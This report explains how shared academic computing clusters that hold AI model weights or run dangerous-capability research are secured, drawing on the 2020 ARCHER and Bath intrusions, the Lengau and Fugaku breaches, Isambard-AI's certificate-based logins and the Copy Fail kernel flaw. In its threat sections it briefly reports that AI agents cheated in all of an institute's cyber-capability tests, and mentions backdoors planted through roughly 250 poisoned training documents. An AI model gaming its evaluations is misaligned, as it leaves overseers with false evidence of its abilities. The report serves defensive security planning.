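# Securing shared academic computing clusters that hold sensitive AI model weights or run dangerous-capability research

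## How a shared research cluster works and what there is to protect

A computing cluster is a group of computers, called nodes, connected by a fast network so that one program can run on many of them at once. Universities and national research centres have long used clusters for high-performance computing (HPC), which includes weather models, molecular simulations and other heavy scientific work. The newest clusters consist largely of graphics processors (GPUs), the chips used to train and run AI models. Alps, at the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre, has 10,752 GPUs. Isambard-AI, which the University of Bristol runs as a national resource for the UK, has 5,448. The university's *Stories from a sovereign AI supercomputer* reports that Isambard-AI had about 1,000 projects and more than 4,000 users in its first year. Some clusters are much smaller, such as the Center for AI Safety's *CAIS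 Compute Cluster*, which has 80 GPUs and serves AI safety researchers.

An AI model is, physically, a file of learned numbers called weights, and whoever copies the file has the model. Guo, Licata and colleagues (2026), writing for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), accordingly name the safeguarding of AI models as a reason to secure clusters, alongside the older worry about sensitive data. Some of the people using these machines also do sensitive work. The UK's AI Security Institute, or AISI, is a government body that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. It has priority access to the public computing programme that includes Isambard-AI, and it sees leading models before their release. (Early access need not mean holding the weights. A developer can keep a model on its own machines and let testers query it there.)

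### One job, from login to storage

Suppose a researcher wants to test a language model with 70 billion parameters. Each parameter is a learned number, commonly stored in 2 bytes, so the weights take up 140 GB.

To use Isambard-AI, a researcher first connects from a laptop to a login node over SSH, the usual program for remote login. Users share the login nodes and may do only light work there: editing files, submitting jobs and checking results, according to *How Isambard works*, from the Bristol Centre for Supercomputing (BriCS), which operates the machine. To run the model, the researcher writes a short script that names the program and the number of GPUs it needs, then submits it to Slurm, the scheduler. Slurm keeps one queue for everybody and starts the job when enough hardware is free, and the researcher can log out in the meantime.

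The job itself runs on a compute node. Each one on Isambard-AI has four GPUs with 96 GB of memory apiece, so the 140 GB model is too big for one GPU but fits across two. Ten hours on two GPUs, half a node, would use five "node hours" of the project's budget, which is fixed in advance. When the job ends, Slurm reassigns the hardware to the next user in the queue.

The weights remain on shared storage, a file system that every login node and compute node can access. BriCS's *Storage spaces* lists limits of 100 GiB for a user's home directory, 5 TiB for a user's working data, and 200 TiB for a project. Our 140 GB model would overflow the home directory (which, on Isambard, can leave its owner unable to log in), but 39 copies would fit in one user's working space and more than 1,500 in the project's. Training produces even larger files. *Evolving HPC services to enable ML workloads on HPE Cray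 EX* (Schuppli, Mujkanovic and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model snapshots users save during training on Alps run to terabytes. The size of our model's file alone would therefore not draw an administrator's attention.

File permissions determine who can read a model stored on the cluster. By default, a user's working directory on Isambard is closed to other users, and a project's directory is open to the project's members. But each project also has a public directory that every user can read, and BriCS warns against putting anything sensitive there. Someone who copied the model there by mistake would expose it to everyone with an account on the cluster.

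### Four zones, and who may enter them

*High-Performance Computing Security* (Guo, Chandramouli et al., 2024, NIST SP 800-223) divides a cluster into four zones. Most later work on the subject uses the same scheme.

| Zone | What it contains | Who may enter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Access | Login nodes, data transfer nodes, web portals; the only zone with a direct connection to outside networks | Every user with an account, and administrators on their way further in |
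| Management | The scheduler, system settings, account services, logs | Administrators only, after extra checks; users can send the scheduler commands but cannot log in |
| Computing | Compute nodes and the fast network between them | Users, through the jobs that the scheduler starts for them |
| Data storage | Shared file systems and archives | Users indirectly, from login, transfer and compute nodes, as far as file permissions allow |

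The boundaries between users are weaker than they look in the table. Guo and colleagues point out that file permissions and the nodes' operating systems are often all that separates one user from another. The storage system typically relies on each connected node to enforce the permissions. Someone who gains "root" (full administrative control) on one compute node may therefore have the equivalent of root across the whole cluster, depending on how its operators have configured it. The protection of the 140 GB model thus depends on every node that can access the file, which on a machine like Isambard-AI means over a thousand nodes.

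Bristol's engineers started from the scheme. *Federated Single Sign-On and Zero Trust Co-design for AI and HPC* (Alam, Woods and colleagues, 2024) describes their design, in which only the access zone faces the internet and administrators use separate accounts whose powers expire. The engineers added a fifth zone for security monitoring and gave no administrator control of the whole system. That limit on control reduces what an attacker can do with a stolen administrator account. It protects less against a flaw in a compute node's operating system, because the node still has to read users' files to run their jobs.

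### Why office security does not transfer

The people on a company network usually work for the same employer, follow the same rules and run a short list of approved programs. *HPC with Enhanced User Separation* (2024), by Prout, Reuther and colleagues, who run the supercomputing centre at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, contrasts this with clusters, where collaborators from several organisations bring different rules and goals. The bigger difference, in their view, is that every cluster user is a software developer, though for most of them software is not their main expertise. Much of what they run is a buggy first draft, written without thought for security. A research cluster can't refuse to run unfamiliar programs, as an office can, because running them is its purpose. Training users would have a limited effect, since a new class arrives at a university every autumn.

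AI work adds to the problem. Schuppli and colleagues find that the machine-learning community is larger and moves faster than the scientific groups they usually serve, and that its shared code is a more attractive target. Attackers can hide malicious code in a model that someone downloads, or in a software package that the user's tools install by mistake in place of another. Some users now also give routine work to AI agents. *Trusted Credentials, Untrusted Behavior* (Li, 2026) describes how these agents commonly act under the user's login, which gives them the same access as the user.

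Security measures can also slow a cluster down. Prout and colleagues note that a delay of a few milliseconds, which makes no difference to someone loading a web page, can significantly slow a job when it occurs in a transfer between two nodes' memories. They report that the patches for Spectre and Meltdown, two processor flaws, reduce performance by 15 to 40 per cent. On a machine the size of Isambard-AI, even a 15 per cent loss would be equivalent to losing about 800 GPUs. Operators have therefore sometimes refused to layer several defences over the same activity, which leaves a cluster vulnerable when somebody finds a new flaw.

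Several standard defences run into this:

- **Virtual machines**, with which cloud companies keep customers apart. Alam and colleagues write that Isambard cannot readily adopt this approach, because users expect the full speed of the hardware.
- **Malware scanning.** The usual tools suit a single computer, and Guo and colleagues consider them too slow for storage that can exceed a petabyte, where a scan can also slow down running jobs.
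- **Firewalls.** Data transfer nodes often do without the kind that all traffic must pass through, again for speed.
- **Operating-system checks.** Nodes can read each other's memory directly over the fast network, and this may bypass the core of the operating system along with the protections it provides.

Prout and colleagues have spent two decades looking for security measures that do not slow a cluster down, and they found plenty, though some make extra work for users and staff. Someone has to install and maintain these measures, though, and public centres are short of staff. BriCS has a team of about 35, according to the University of Bristol's *One year of Isambard-AI, the UK's fastest AI supercomputer*.

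### What there is to protect

An attacker can steal an asset, tamper with it, or stop its owners from using it. The harm from each depends a good deal on the asset.

**Unreleased or restricted weights.** Many models on an academic cluster are public downloads, so nobody needs to steal them. If a model has been kept back by its developer or lent under conditions, theft can't be undone, because the thief can run it anywhere and the developer can no longer monitor its use or cut anyone off. Tampering is harder to notice than theft. *AI Integrity (2026)*, a US policy report, covers attacks ranging from sabotage to backdoors (hidden behaviours set off by a chosen trigger) and "secret loyalties". An attacker may not have to touch the weights. A study run on Isambard-AI by the AI company Anthropic, AISI and the Alan Turing Institute found that roughly 250 malicious documents in the training data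 were enough to plant a backdoor, and that the size of the model barely mattered. Shared folders of training text therefore need protection too. Weights can also be lost outright, since BriCS backs up none of Isambard's storage. One project there, UK-LLM, which builds language models for Welsh, Cornish and other British languages, has used more than half a million GPU hours, equal to the entire machine for almost four days. A team that loses its only copy of a model has to find a similar amount of computing time to train it again.

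**Models without refusals.** Developers train most public models to decline harmful requests. To find out what a model could do in the wrong hands, safety researchers sometimes train a copy further until it stops declining. If the original is public, a thief who takes this copy saves only the effort of the extra training. If the original is restricted, the thief gets a capable model with its safeguards already removed. Someone could also tamper with the research by swapping in a weaker copy, which would make the model look safer than it is. Losing the copy is usually less serious than theft or tampering, since researchers can repeat the training. The altered copy in our example is also 140 GB, so nobody could tell it from the harmless original by looking at a list of files and sizes.

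**Private test sets** are questions that evaluators keep secret so that no model can learn the answers beforehand. If the questions leak, they can end up in training data, and a high score may then reflect memorized answers. If someone changes the answer key, the scores of every model tested afterwards are corrupted, perhaps for months before anyone checks. If the set is lost, experts have to write a new one, and its results can't be compared directly with the old ones.

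**Hazardous evaluation results.** A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do or help with something seriously harmful, such as a cyberattack or weapons work. When the model succeeds, the record of the test may contain a working attack or a correct answer to a question about weapons, which a thief can use without a model or a GPU. The record can also be very small. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) makes a similar point about research know-how, some of which a person can pass on in a short conversation or pick up from a glance at a screen. Tampering with results could lead a developer or a government to treat a dangerous model as safe. Losing access during a pre-release test would leave them to judge the model without that evidence.

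**Login credentials.** A stolen password or SSH key gives an intruder access to whatever its owner can reach, and researchers often belong to several projects at once. An intruder who can alter account records can also let others in or expand an existing user's access. Operators sometimes respond to a theft by locking everyone out, which disrupts all users' work.

**Computing time.** Isambard-AI's chips are worth around £25,000 each, or about £136 million in total. Every call for access has drawn more demand than the machine can meet, so stolen computing time leaves less for research. People have already tried to use the Swiss centre's infrastructure to crack captchas, the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots. An attacker could also tamper with other people's jobs so that they finish but give wrong answers. Users can cause harm by accident too, and BriCS's *Slurm Job Management* warns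 that querying the queue too often can disrupt every job on the system. Prout and colleagues expect a breach to stop all jobs for days while the system is rebuilt. They say the centre may also miss out on new grants, and its users may no longer be able to trust the data and results already on the machine.

### Who might attack

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, 2024) grades attackers by their resources and matches them to five security levels, SL1 to SL5. Four kinds of attacker are worth considering for a research cluster.

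- Criminals mostly want the computing time, to use or to sell, and may never look at what the cluster stores.
- Insiders already have an account, sometimes an administrator's, and can do damage by accident as well as on purpose.
- States may want the weights or the evaluation results themselves, and the most capable of them can spend years and large budgets on getting them.
- An AI agent under test may look for a way around the rules of its own evaluation, and in July 2026 AISI reported cheating in all of its tests of cyberattack ability.

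## Logging in: how stolen keys spread intrusions, and what can replace them

Most research clusters let people log in with an SSH key, which is a pair of matching files. The user puts the public half on every machine they want to log in to and keeps the private half to themselves. When they connect, their computer proves that it holds the private half without sending it, so nobody listening on the network can pick up a password. But anyone who copies the private file can give the same proof from anywhere, so the cluster can't tell them from the owner.

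The owner can lock a private key with a passphrase. The program that creates keys prompts for one, but it accepts a weak or empty one. Davenport (2026) explains in *An Attack on the Nation’s Supercomputers* that the people who run a cluster hold only the public keys, which don't show whether the private keys have passphrases or which computers they are stored on. A centre can require passphrases in its rules, but it can't check whether users comply.

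One stolen key can give an intruder access to several centres because many researchers have accounts at more than one. In 2020 the UK had about 40 university clusters, around six regional machines and one national supercomputer. Davenport says that users start on their own university's cluster and move up to larger machines, and that the heaviest users and their research students get accounts on as many machines as they can. Many keep private keys on the clusters themselves because they find it tedious to type a password each time they copy data between machines. SSH also stores a list of the machines each user has visited, often with the settings for connecting to them, which can show an intruder where to try a stolen key.

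Anyone who gains root on one cluster can read all of this for every user who stores it there. The safety of a restricted model at a national centre therefore depends partly on the security of small university clusters its staff have never seen. Bath's cluster cost £1.2 million and the national machine cost £43 million, but many people had logins for both kinds.

### From Stakkato to May 2020

Years earlier, intrusions had spread in much the same way through stolen passwords. In 2003 and 2004 an intruder known as Stakkato altered the SSH programs on university computers so that they recorded passwords as people logged in to other machines. The intruder used those passwords to break into more universities, supercomputing centres in Europe and the United States, and the network company Cisco, which lost some of the source code for its routers. Investigators traced the attacks to a teenager in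 Uppsala, Sweden. Switching to keys protected users from this kind of password theft, but it left a secret that never expires in a file on a shared disk.

In May 2020 intruders used stolen keys to move between European research centres. On 11 May the operators of ARCHER, then the UK's national supercomputer, closed it after someone exploited its login nodes. The same day bwHPC, which coordinates university clusters in the German state of Baden-Württemberg, took five machines offline. The Leibniz Supercomputing Centre (LRZ) near Munich and the Jülich research centre disconnected systems on 14 May, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) closed outside access on 16 May.

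The incident team of EGI, a federation that provides computing to European researchers, published a warning about a group that was using stolen SSH credentials to move between academic data centres. The team listed victims in China, Europe and North America, and said the group's purpose was to mine cryptocurrency on the victims' processors.

### Eleven days at Bath

The centres said little in their notices about what happened inside them. Davenport, a mathematician who was incident commander at the University of Bath, has published a much fuller account of the intrusion at one of the smaller victims.

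Bath's cluster, Balena, had 400 users, half of them students. The campus was closed for Covid, with no IT staff on site, and the university was a week away from its first online exams. It had no incident plan for the cluster. The cluster's manager was on paternity leave, but he received the first warning because he sat on a working group for the regional machines. He forwarded it to Balena's system administrator at 23:23 on 11 May. The subject line mentioned "issues" with ARCHER, wording that Davenport considers too weak. Staff began working on the problem together fourteen hours later, at 13:36 the next day, and asked Davenport to take charge.

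On Tuesday afternoon the IT security manager identified an account through which the intruders could reach Balena. Just after six the administrator reported no sign that anybody had gained root, and advised blocking connections from Balena to the outside. Davenport agreed within three minutes. But on Wednesday at 14:40 the administrator concluded that the intruders had compromised the cluster, and at 15:27, forty hours after the first email, he told users that it was offline.

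Late that night, staff at another UK centre sent a description of two files their intruder had used. One gave the intruder root access, and the other was probably a toolkit for altering log files. The staff included digital fingerprints of both files but warned that these might differ between machines. Davenport told his team to ignore the fingerprints, because nobody could have a legitimate reason to keep a program with root privileges under the first file's name.

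The team then had to decide whose credentials to cancel. On Wednesday evening the staff of Isambard, a regional machine that preceded Isambard-AI, suggested disabling every SSH key, since keys were the likely means of spread. Davenport noted that this would cause users a lot of trouble. Passwords were a wider problem, because people logged in to Balena with the same password they used for every other university service. Standard practice would have been to reset all 25,000 accounts, just before the exams, but Davenport limited the reset to people who had used Balena between 3 and 15 May.

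That was probably the right decision for a university that week, but it was based on little evidence. Davenport writes that there was no evidence the intruders had installed a program to collect passwords, but that "it's hard to prove such a negative". It is even harder when the attackers at other sites seem to have had a tool for altering logs. Bath also had a rule against keeping sensitive data on the cluster, so a centre that stores restricted weights would have had more to lose from a wrong guess.

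Balena returned to service on the afternoon of Friday 22 May, nine days after it closed. Its administrators still did not know how the intruders had gained root. (Bath updated the machine only about once a year, though Davenport thinks the flaw was one that no patch yet covered.)

### Who told whom

Davenport's strongest criticism is of communication. The warning that reached ARCHER went from Jülich to the German branch of the computer maker Cray, then to Cray's British branch, and finally to Edinburgh. No official channel between the national centres carried it. Within the UK, the staff of regional machines shared details among themselves, and universities outside that group were much worse off than Bath.

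Messages also went astray within Bath. On Wednesday morning Davenport learned that the university's mail system was marking the incident emails as spam. Reports to management went no further than the director of IT, which left the head of the university "pretty angry". The senior official for research first heard of the incident as a rumour, a week after it began. A reference to SSH keys was removed from one draft notice when a deputy director approved it. On 18 May the national incident team for higher education asked for a long list of details, most of which Bath had already sent.

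These delays matter because a stolen key works at each centre where its owner has an account until that centre removes the public half from its own machines. The centre that discovers a theft usually can't do this for the others, so somebody has to tell them about it.

### Was it about mining?

The technical press adopted the mining explanation on 16 May, but Davenport reports that he and others were unconvinced and thought mining might well be camouflage. His reasons are mostly gaps in the evidence. On 19 May he told the university's leadership that Balena showed signs of unauthorised access and preparatory work, but that there was no evidence either way on whether anything had been taken. Six years later, he writes that "the UNCLAS community", meaning everyone without access to classified information, "still doesn't know what the hack was".

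EGI's incident team did have evidence of mining at some sites, so that explanation can't be dismissed completely. The two accounts can both be true. One group may have mined where that was easy and used other machines for something else, or two groups may have been active in the same weeks. A previously unknown route to root is valuable, and it seems wasteful to use one for mining on ordinary processors. This slightly favours Davenport's account, although criminals do find or buy such flaws. For a centre with restricted weights, the motive matters less than one might expect, because an intruder with root can read the weights whatever they came for, and could sell them.

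### Lengau, 2026

Intruders broke into Lengau, the flagship cluster of South Africa's Centre for High Performance Computing, and used it to mine cryptocurrency. Users noticed on 25 May 2026 that the machine was running slowly, according to MyBroadband's *South Africa's flagship supercomputer hacked* (2026). Staff shut down the compute nodes, restored their software to its original state and let users back in. On 30 May the intruders attacked again. The centre took Lengau offline, cut its internet connections in both directions and told users that usernames, passwords, private keys and stored data were likely compromised. It expected the machine to stay closed until at least 8 June.

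The centre's parent body, the Council for Scientific and Industrial Research, later took a milder view of the damage. In The Citizen's *Cybersecurity breach forces SA's supercomputer offline*, a spokesperson confirmed that the breach appeared to affect credentials and authentication keys, but said there was no evidence that anyone had compromised research data. The two statements don't quite contradict each other, because the centre gave a cautious estimate a day or so into its investigation, while the council reported what investigators had found. However, the intruder may have held the researchers' own credentials, and copying a file with its owner's login leaves much the same trace as when the owner copies it.

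It is still unclear how the intruders got into Lengau. *Cause of breach on SA's supercomputer revealed* (Mzekandaba, 2026) reports that South Africa's science minister told Parliament in August that the cause was "vulnerabilities associated with the legacy high-performance computing system". Lengau dates from 2016, and the minister said that its original vendors no longer fully support some of its parts. That points to a software flaw but does not explain why the intruders were back within five days. They may have used the same flaw twice, since staff reopened the machine before establishing the cause. Or they may still have had valid passwords and keys from the first intrusion, since restoring a compute node's software does not cancel a stolen login.

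The Lengau intrusion resembles what happened in 2020 in that the machine was old, the attackers got in through or alongside its software, and outsiders obtained private keys. It differs in that nobody has reported the attackers moving from Lengau to other centres, and that cryptocurrency mining exposed them. MyBroadband estimates that mining on Lengau's 1,368 ordinary nodes could earn thousands of rands a day, or a few hundred US dollars. To earn even that, the attackers had to slow the machine for everybody, which drew complaints that copying a 140 GB model would not have.

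The centre has since added monitoring for abnormal workloads and suspicious logins, according to w.media's *Crypto-mining attack hits Lengau supercomputer as South Africa readies upgrade* (2026). A replacement four times as fast should be complete by March 2027. It will replace the unsupported parts, but any stolen keys would still work if the new machine accepts the old ones.

### Fugaku, November 2026

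The most detailed figures on stolen keys come from Japan. Fugaku, the world's fastest supercomputer in 2020, is in Kobe, where the national research institute RIKEN runs it for researchers across the country. *Japan Shuts Down Fugaku Supercomputer After Cyberattack* (Jungco, 2026) reports that intruders got in through a public web page that displayed the machine's status. From there they reached the internal network that staff use to operate the system, and they took control of several servers between 10 and 13 November.

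The intruders did not need to steal a user's key to enter Fugaku, but RIKEN found traces of somebody collecting 430 private keys from users' home directories, mostly for reaching supercomputers and cloud services elsewhere. GameBusiness.jp's *「富岳」不正アクセス、原因は脆弱性ではなく「設定の組み合わせ」* (2026) gives the breakdown from RIKEN's report to the science ministry, in which 197 of the keys had a passphrase and 233 did not. So 54 per cent of the keys could be used at once, even though they belonged to professional researchers and the 2020 intrusions had long since shown why passphrases matter. The figure covers only the keys that the intruders gathered, and they may have preferred unprotected ones. As Davenport points out, a centre that users log in to can never see for itself whether their keys have passphrases.

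The intruders tried some of the credentials on other systems. RIKEN has not said which systems, or whether the attempts succeeded.

*スパコン「富岳」に不正アクセス、運用を停止 利用者4597人の情報や外部接続の鍵が流出の恐れ* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, sets out RIKEN's response hour by hour. Staff and their contractor noticed suspicious traffic on 12 November, confirmed the intrusion at 16:33 on the 13th, and closed Fugaku twelve hours later. They informed the other centres in Japan's shared computing network at 10:51 on 15 November, 42 hours after the confirmation. That afternoon they emailed users and cancelled every user's login key. The intruders could therefore have used a key taken on 10 November for five days before its owner heard about the theft. Cancelling the keys at Fugaku also did not stop them working at other centres, so RIKEN had to ask its users to revoke the stolen keys at each place that accepted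 them.

RIKEN told users what had been taken sooner than the informal chain of 2020 did, and its reports are unusually specific. The weak point seems to be the delay in warning partner centres, which could have blocked the affected users themselves. Kyoto University, one of those centres, decided the day the news came out to require multi-factor login on its own supercomputer, according to 凤凰网's *日本顶级超算“富岳”遭入侵，4597人信息或遭泄露* (2026), which relays a report by Nikkei Asia. Multi-factor login requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, so a stolen key alone is not enough.

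The intruders also took a key that gave administrator access to Fugaku's servers. 日本時事新聞's *富岳不正アクセス、住所や電話番号も漏えい前提に 理研が第2報、外部接続の鍵430件* (2026) reports that the science minister said RIKEN had informed him of this on 14 November. That evening, about sixteen hours after closing the machine, staff replaced the administrators' keys. The same authentication system held the names and email addresses of up to 375 users of Rikyū, RIKEN's 1,600-GPU AI machine, which had been in full service for less than a month. A centre that adds an AI cluster to an existing login system exposes the cluster's users to that system's weaknesses.

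### A login that expires

Davenport concludes that SSH keys suited a time when attackers were outside, listening on the network, but do not suit one when attackers are already on some of the machines. The engineers of Isambard-AI were able to design logins afresh. Alam and colleagues describe the system they built in under six months, which gives nobody a permanent key to the cluster.

A researcher can register for Isambard only if a project leader has named them in a web portal, even if they have a valid university account. They then prove who they are by logging in at their own university, an arrangement known as federated identity. The result is passed to Isambard by MyAccessID, a service in a network that connects more than 8,000 universities and services around the world. If the researcher leaves their university and loses the account there, they also lose access to Isambard, and nobody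 in Bristol has to remove them.

To reach a login node, the researcher still creates an SSH key, but the cluster does not accept the key by itself. The steps are as follows:

1. The researcher runs a small program on their laptop, which sends the public half of the key to Isambard and opens a login page in the browser.
2. They log in through their university, with a second factor.
3. The portal checks which projects they currently belong to.
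4. Isambard signs the public half together with that list and an expiry time. The signed result is an SSH certificate.
5. The researcher connects through a "jump host", a stripped-down computer that does nothing except pass SSH connections on to the login nodes.

When the certificate expires, the researcher has to log in again to get a new one. A permanent key works until somebody deletes it from the cluster, which may never happen. Suppose certificates last twelve hours (Alam and colleagues say only that the period is short). A key stolen on 3 May 2020, the start of the period that Bath treated as compromised, would have stopped working by the next morning. The permanent keys still worked on 12 May, when Bath's staff first met to discuss the attack.

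The researcher has a separate Linux account for each project. If they work on a restricted model in one project and install a malicious package in another, the package runs under an account that has no rights to the model. This protects well against the accidents and bad downloads that are common in AI research. It protects much less against a thief with a stolen certificate, because each certificate covers all of its owner's active projects.

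Administrators log in through a separate private network and must confirm their identity with a hardware key, a small physical device whose secret an intruder cannot copy like a file. An intruder cannot use a researcher's stolen certificate to get in this way. At Fugaku, by contrast, intruders could steal the administrator key over the network.

NCC Group, a commercial security company, watches the logs around the clock. The university's central IT department, which is independent of the Isambard team, manages the programs that forward log data from the jump hosts and login nodes. People outside the team also control a "kill switch" that can cut off one user, or block everyone by closing the jump hosts, even when the team in Bristol is asleep. Administrators' connections have a similar switch.

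### What it would have stopped in 2020

Alam and colleagues do not test their design against the 2020 intrusions. Comparing the two suggests that the design would have blocked the intruders' usual way in, but much less of what they did once inside.

| What the intruders did | What Isambard-AI's login design would have changed | What would have remained possible |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Logged in with keys stolen at other centres | The keys alone would have failed, for want of a current certificate | Using a certificate before it expired, or taking over a user's laptop or university account |
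| Gained root through an unknown flaw | Nothing directly; fewer intruders would have got far enough to try | The same attack by anyone with a valid login |
| Possibly collected passwords on the cluster | Users type their passwords at their own university, so the cluster never receives them | Collecting passwords on the user's own computer |
| Collected private keys for other machines | Nothing | Copying any key that a user had stored on the cluster |
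| Moved on to the next centre | Nothing, unless the next centre had a similar system | Entering any centre that accepted a plain key |
| Probably altered log files | Copies in a separate security zone would have survived | Interfering with logs before the copies left the machine |

The change in the top row is the most valuable, because everything Bath's staff did in those eleven days followed from a stolen login from elsewhere working on Balena. With certificates, thieves at Jülich or Edinburgh would have found public keys and perhaps some private ones, but none of these would have given access to Isambard without a fresh login. Multi-factor login at Balena alone would have protected against stolen keys about as well, as Kyoto's reaction to Fugaku suggests. Certificates also expire, which limits the damage if someone still steals a working login.

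The weakest rows concern machines at other centres. An Isambard user can still create an ordinary private key for another cluster and leave it in their home directory, where an intruder with root could read it. Isambard would then be the source of the next theft, as Fugaku was in November. A centre can secure its own logins, but it can't stop its users from storing keys to other centres unless those centres stop accepting them. This is an argument for national funders to require certificates or multi-factor login at every centre they pay for, including the small ones, because a centre that upgrades alone mostly benefits itself.

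The kill switch and the monitoring would have saved time if somebody had noticed the intrusion. Fourteen hours passed because an email did not sound urgent, and Bath then took three minutes to agree to block outgoing connections. An outside company that watches logs overnight might have shortened the delay, but it would have found the intruders harder to detect because they used real credentials and their logins looked like those of the researchers. A job that an intruder has already submitted to the scheduler may keep running after the connection is cut, so staff would have to cancel it separately.

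Fugaku is a different case, because its intruders did not come through the login system. Isambard's web services sit behind the same identity check as its login nodes, and its administrators' network is not open to the internet. RIKEN now plans a similar separation between its public pages and its management network. It first suspected a software flaw, but by December it had concluded that the intruders exploited a combination of individual settings, which no patch would have fixed. A design with many zones, accounts and rules has more barriers than Fugaku seems to have had, but it also has more settings that someone could get wrong.

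### What its designers found wanting

Alam and colleagues, who designed the system, raise a version of this problem. The first of several shortcomings they list in the 2024 system is that its division into zones can be confusing and will become harder to manage as services and users increase. At the time the machine had 168 GPUs, about 3 per cent of its present number, and the largest reported trial of the system was a workshop in which 45 trainees opened notebooks at once. They proposed a remedy that was as much cultural as technical, which was to make security part of the everyday work of the people who build and run the services.

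Their other concerns are these:

- Some of the tools came from the world of cloud computing, and few supercomputing centres had used them. Connecting them to the normal work of cluster administrators may take extra development.
- The federation covers universities and research institutions. Companies and government bodies, including the AI Security Institute, need accounts from a substitute service that the Isambard team manages.
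- Encryption protects the login process, but the fast network between nodes and the shared file systems mostly do without it, partly for reasons of speed.

The paper gives too little attention to the substitute accounts. A university researcher who changes jobs loses access as soon as the old university closes their account. The substitute service has no link to an employer, so when somebody leaves a company or a ministry, a person presumably has to tell Bristol. Users from companies and ministries are also the most likely to bring sensitive models.

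Federation carries its own risk, because users log in through their universities. Alam and colleagues acknowledge that the worldwide network behind MyAccessID has little control over how carefully each member checks identities. The system guarantees a hardware key for administrators, but the strength of other users' second factor may depend on their home institution. A thief who takes over a university account that is still in good standing can request a new certificate every day. At Bath in 2020, 25,000 people used a single sign-on system, and shortly before the attack someone had tricked a payroll administrator and set up automatic forwarding on his email.

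The team planned an independent assessment against the UK government's cyber security framework, then certification under the international standard ISO 27001. It also planned more encryption and better separation of users on the cluster. None of these steps deals with an AI agent that misbehaves under its owner's login. Multi-factor login does not protect against this either, because the owner completes the check before the agent starts.

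## Unpatched software and emergency shutdowns

Once someone has logged in to a cluster, the safety of other users' files depends mostly on the operating system, usually Linux. Its core, the kernel, controls memory, files and each user's rights, and people occasionally find flaws in it that let an ordinary user gain root. These flaws are easier to exploit on a shared cluster than on a personal laptop, because hundreds or thousands of people are already allowed to run code there and an attacker needs only one stolen login or malicious package to do the same.

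Standard severity scores can understate the danger to a cluster, because a flaw scores lower if the attacker needs an account first. A Linux flaw called Copy Fail, which became public on 29 April 2026, scored 7.8 out of 10, or "high" (UCLA, *Linux Kernel Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability (Copy Fail)*, 2026). EGI's vulnerability group called the same flaw critical, gave member sites 13 days to patch, apply a stopgap or switch off the affected services, and threatened to suspend any that did not (EGI SVG, *CRITICAL risk Linux kernel vulnerability*, 2026).

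### Why clusters fall behind

A new kernel normally takes effect only when a computer restarts, and a restart kills whatever is running. To avoid that, staff can "drain" the cluster, which means starting no new jobs and waiting for the current ones to finish. Davenport says draining could take a week or more at Bath, where a job could run for a week. He thinks jobs of that length make it hard to update more often than once a year, which was Bath's rate.

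Balena's age made the problem worse. It ran Scientific Linux 6.9, a version that Bath had frozen, and the company that had assembled the cluster had gone into liquidation. During the 2020 intrusion, the system administrator spent days trying to rebuild the machine on version 6.10 but had trouble with the file system, which came from another supplier. The team gave up and returned to an updated 6.9.

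The file system is a common obstacle to kernel updates because parts of it run inside the kernel, so a new kernel may need a new version of the file system. In July 2026, all GPU nodes at Hamburg University of Technology (TUHH) were switched off because of a kernel flaw. By 8 July the university had a corrected kernel ready to test, according to TUHH's *HPC Partially/Fully Shut Down* (2026), but it also needed an overdue update to Lustre, its shared file system. The last nodes came back on 20 July. TUHH's *HPC Back to Stable Operation* (2026) reports that in mid-August some nodes still had only limited access to the storage, and staff were building the Lustre software themselves while they waited for an official release.

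GPU drivers also run partly inside the kernel, so centres tend to update the kernel, drivers and other system software together. Clemson University fixed Copy Fail during the same spring maintenance in which it upgraded its NVIDIA driver and Slurm (*Spring 2026 Maintenance is Complete!*, 2026). Updates can also break users' programs. Singapore's National Supercomputing Centre (NSCC) planned to patch one machine in about 20 hours in June but had to extend the work twice. It then warned users that programs relying on the system's default version of OpenMPI, a common library for running one program on many nodes, might fail. NSCC's *Change to SSH Access Method for ASPIRE 2A and ASPIRE 2A+ System* (2026) collects the notices.

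### Copy Fail

Taeyang Lee, a researcher at the security company Theori, found Copy Fail with the company's AI code-analysis tool, which Theori (2026) says took about an hour. The flaw had been in Linux since 2017, and CERT-EU's *High Vulnerability in the Linux Kernel ("Copy Fail")* (2026) lists every mainstream version of Linux with a kernel built since then as affected.

Lee reported Copy Fail to the Linux kernel's security team on 23 March, and the developers added a fix to the source code on 1 April. But most clusters get their kernels from a distributor such as Red Hat or AlmaLinux, which has to package and test each fix. When Theori published the flaw four weeks later, several centres were still waiting for a package. A working attack was public within a day. Within days, the US cybersecurity agency CISA had added Copy Fail to its list of flaws that attackers are known to use, according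 to The Stack's *Copy Fail exploitation has begun*.

Harvard shut its login nodes on the evening of 29 April. It first said that running jobs would continue, according to the notices reproduced in IsDown's *Login and OOD node access restricted due to serious security issue* (2026). The next day, staff decided they had to restart every node, which ended all unfinished jobs. The outage lasted about 16 hours. Penn State's *Security Advisory 2026-04-30* (2026) explains that the university restarted its cluster at once, killing every job, because it preferred that to further exposure.

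Norway's national provider, Sigma2, began restricting access at 11:30 on 30 April. Two hours later it turned off a platform for research services because of the extent of the problem. Sigma2's *Security incident, copy.fail* (2026) shows the supercomputers Saga, Betzy and Olivia back in production at 19:42, a little over eight hours after the restrictions began. Sigma2 kept the wider incident open for three days. It reported no sign that anyone had misused user data.

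The Swiss university EPFL set no common policy and left each unit to judge the risk. Its computing group closed the login nodes but let running jobs continue while staff searched the logs. They also checked installed programs for tampering and changed passwords for critical services. EPFL's *Security Update* (2026) reports no sign of a compromise, and the group expected to restore part of the service the following morning.

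These findings are partly reassuring, because the centres closed quickly and a check like EPFL's can catch a program that an intruder has altered. But an intruder who only read a file would have left much less evidence.

### The July lockdowns

More serious Linux flaws followed Copy Fail. By 7 July, the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Linux Kernel Privilege Escalation to Root Vulnerabilities Tracker* (2026) listed nine for the year and marked all of them as having public attack code. Two flaws account for most of the closures in early July.

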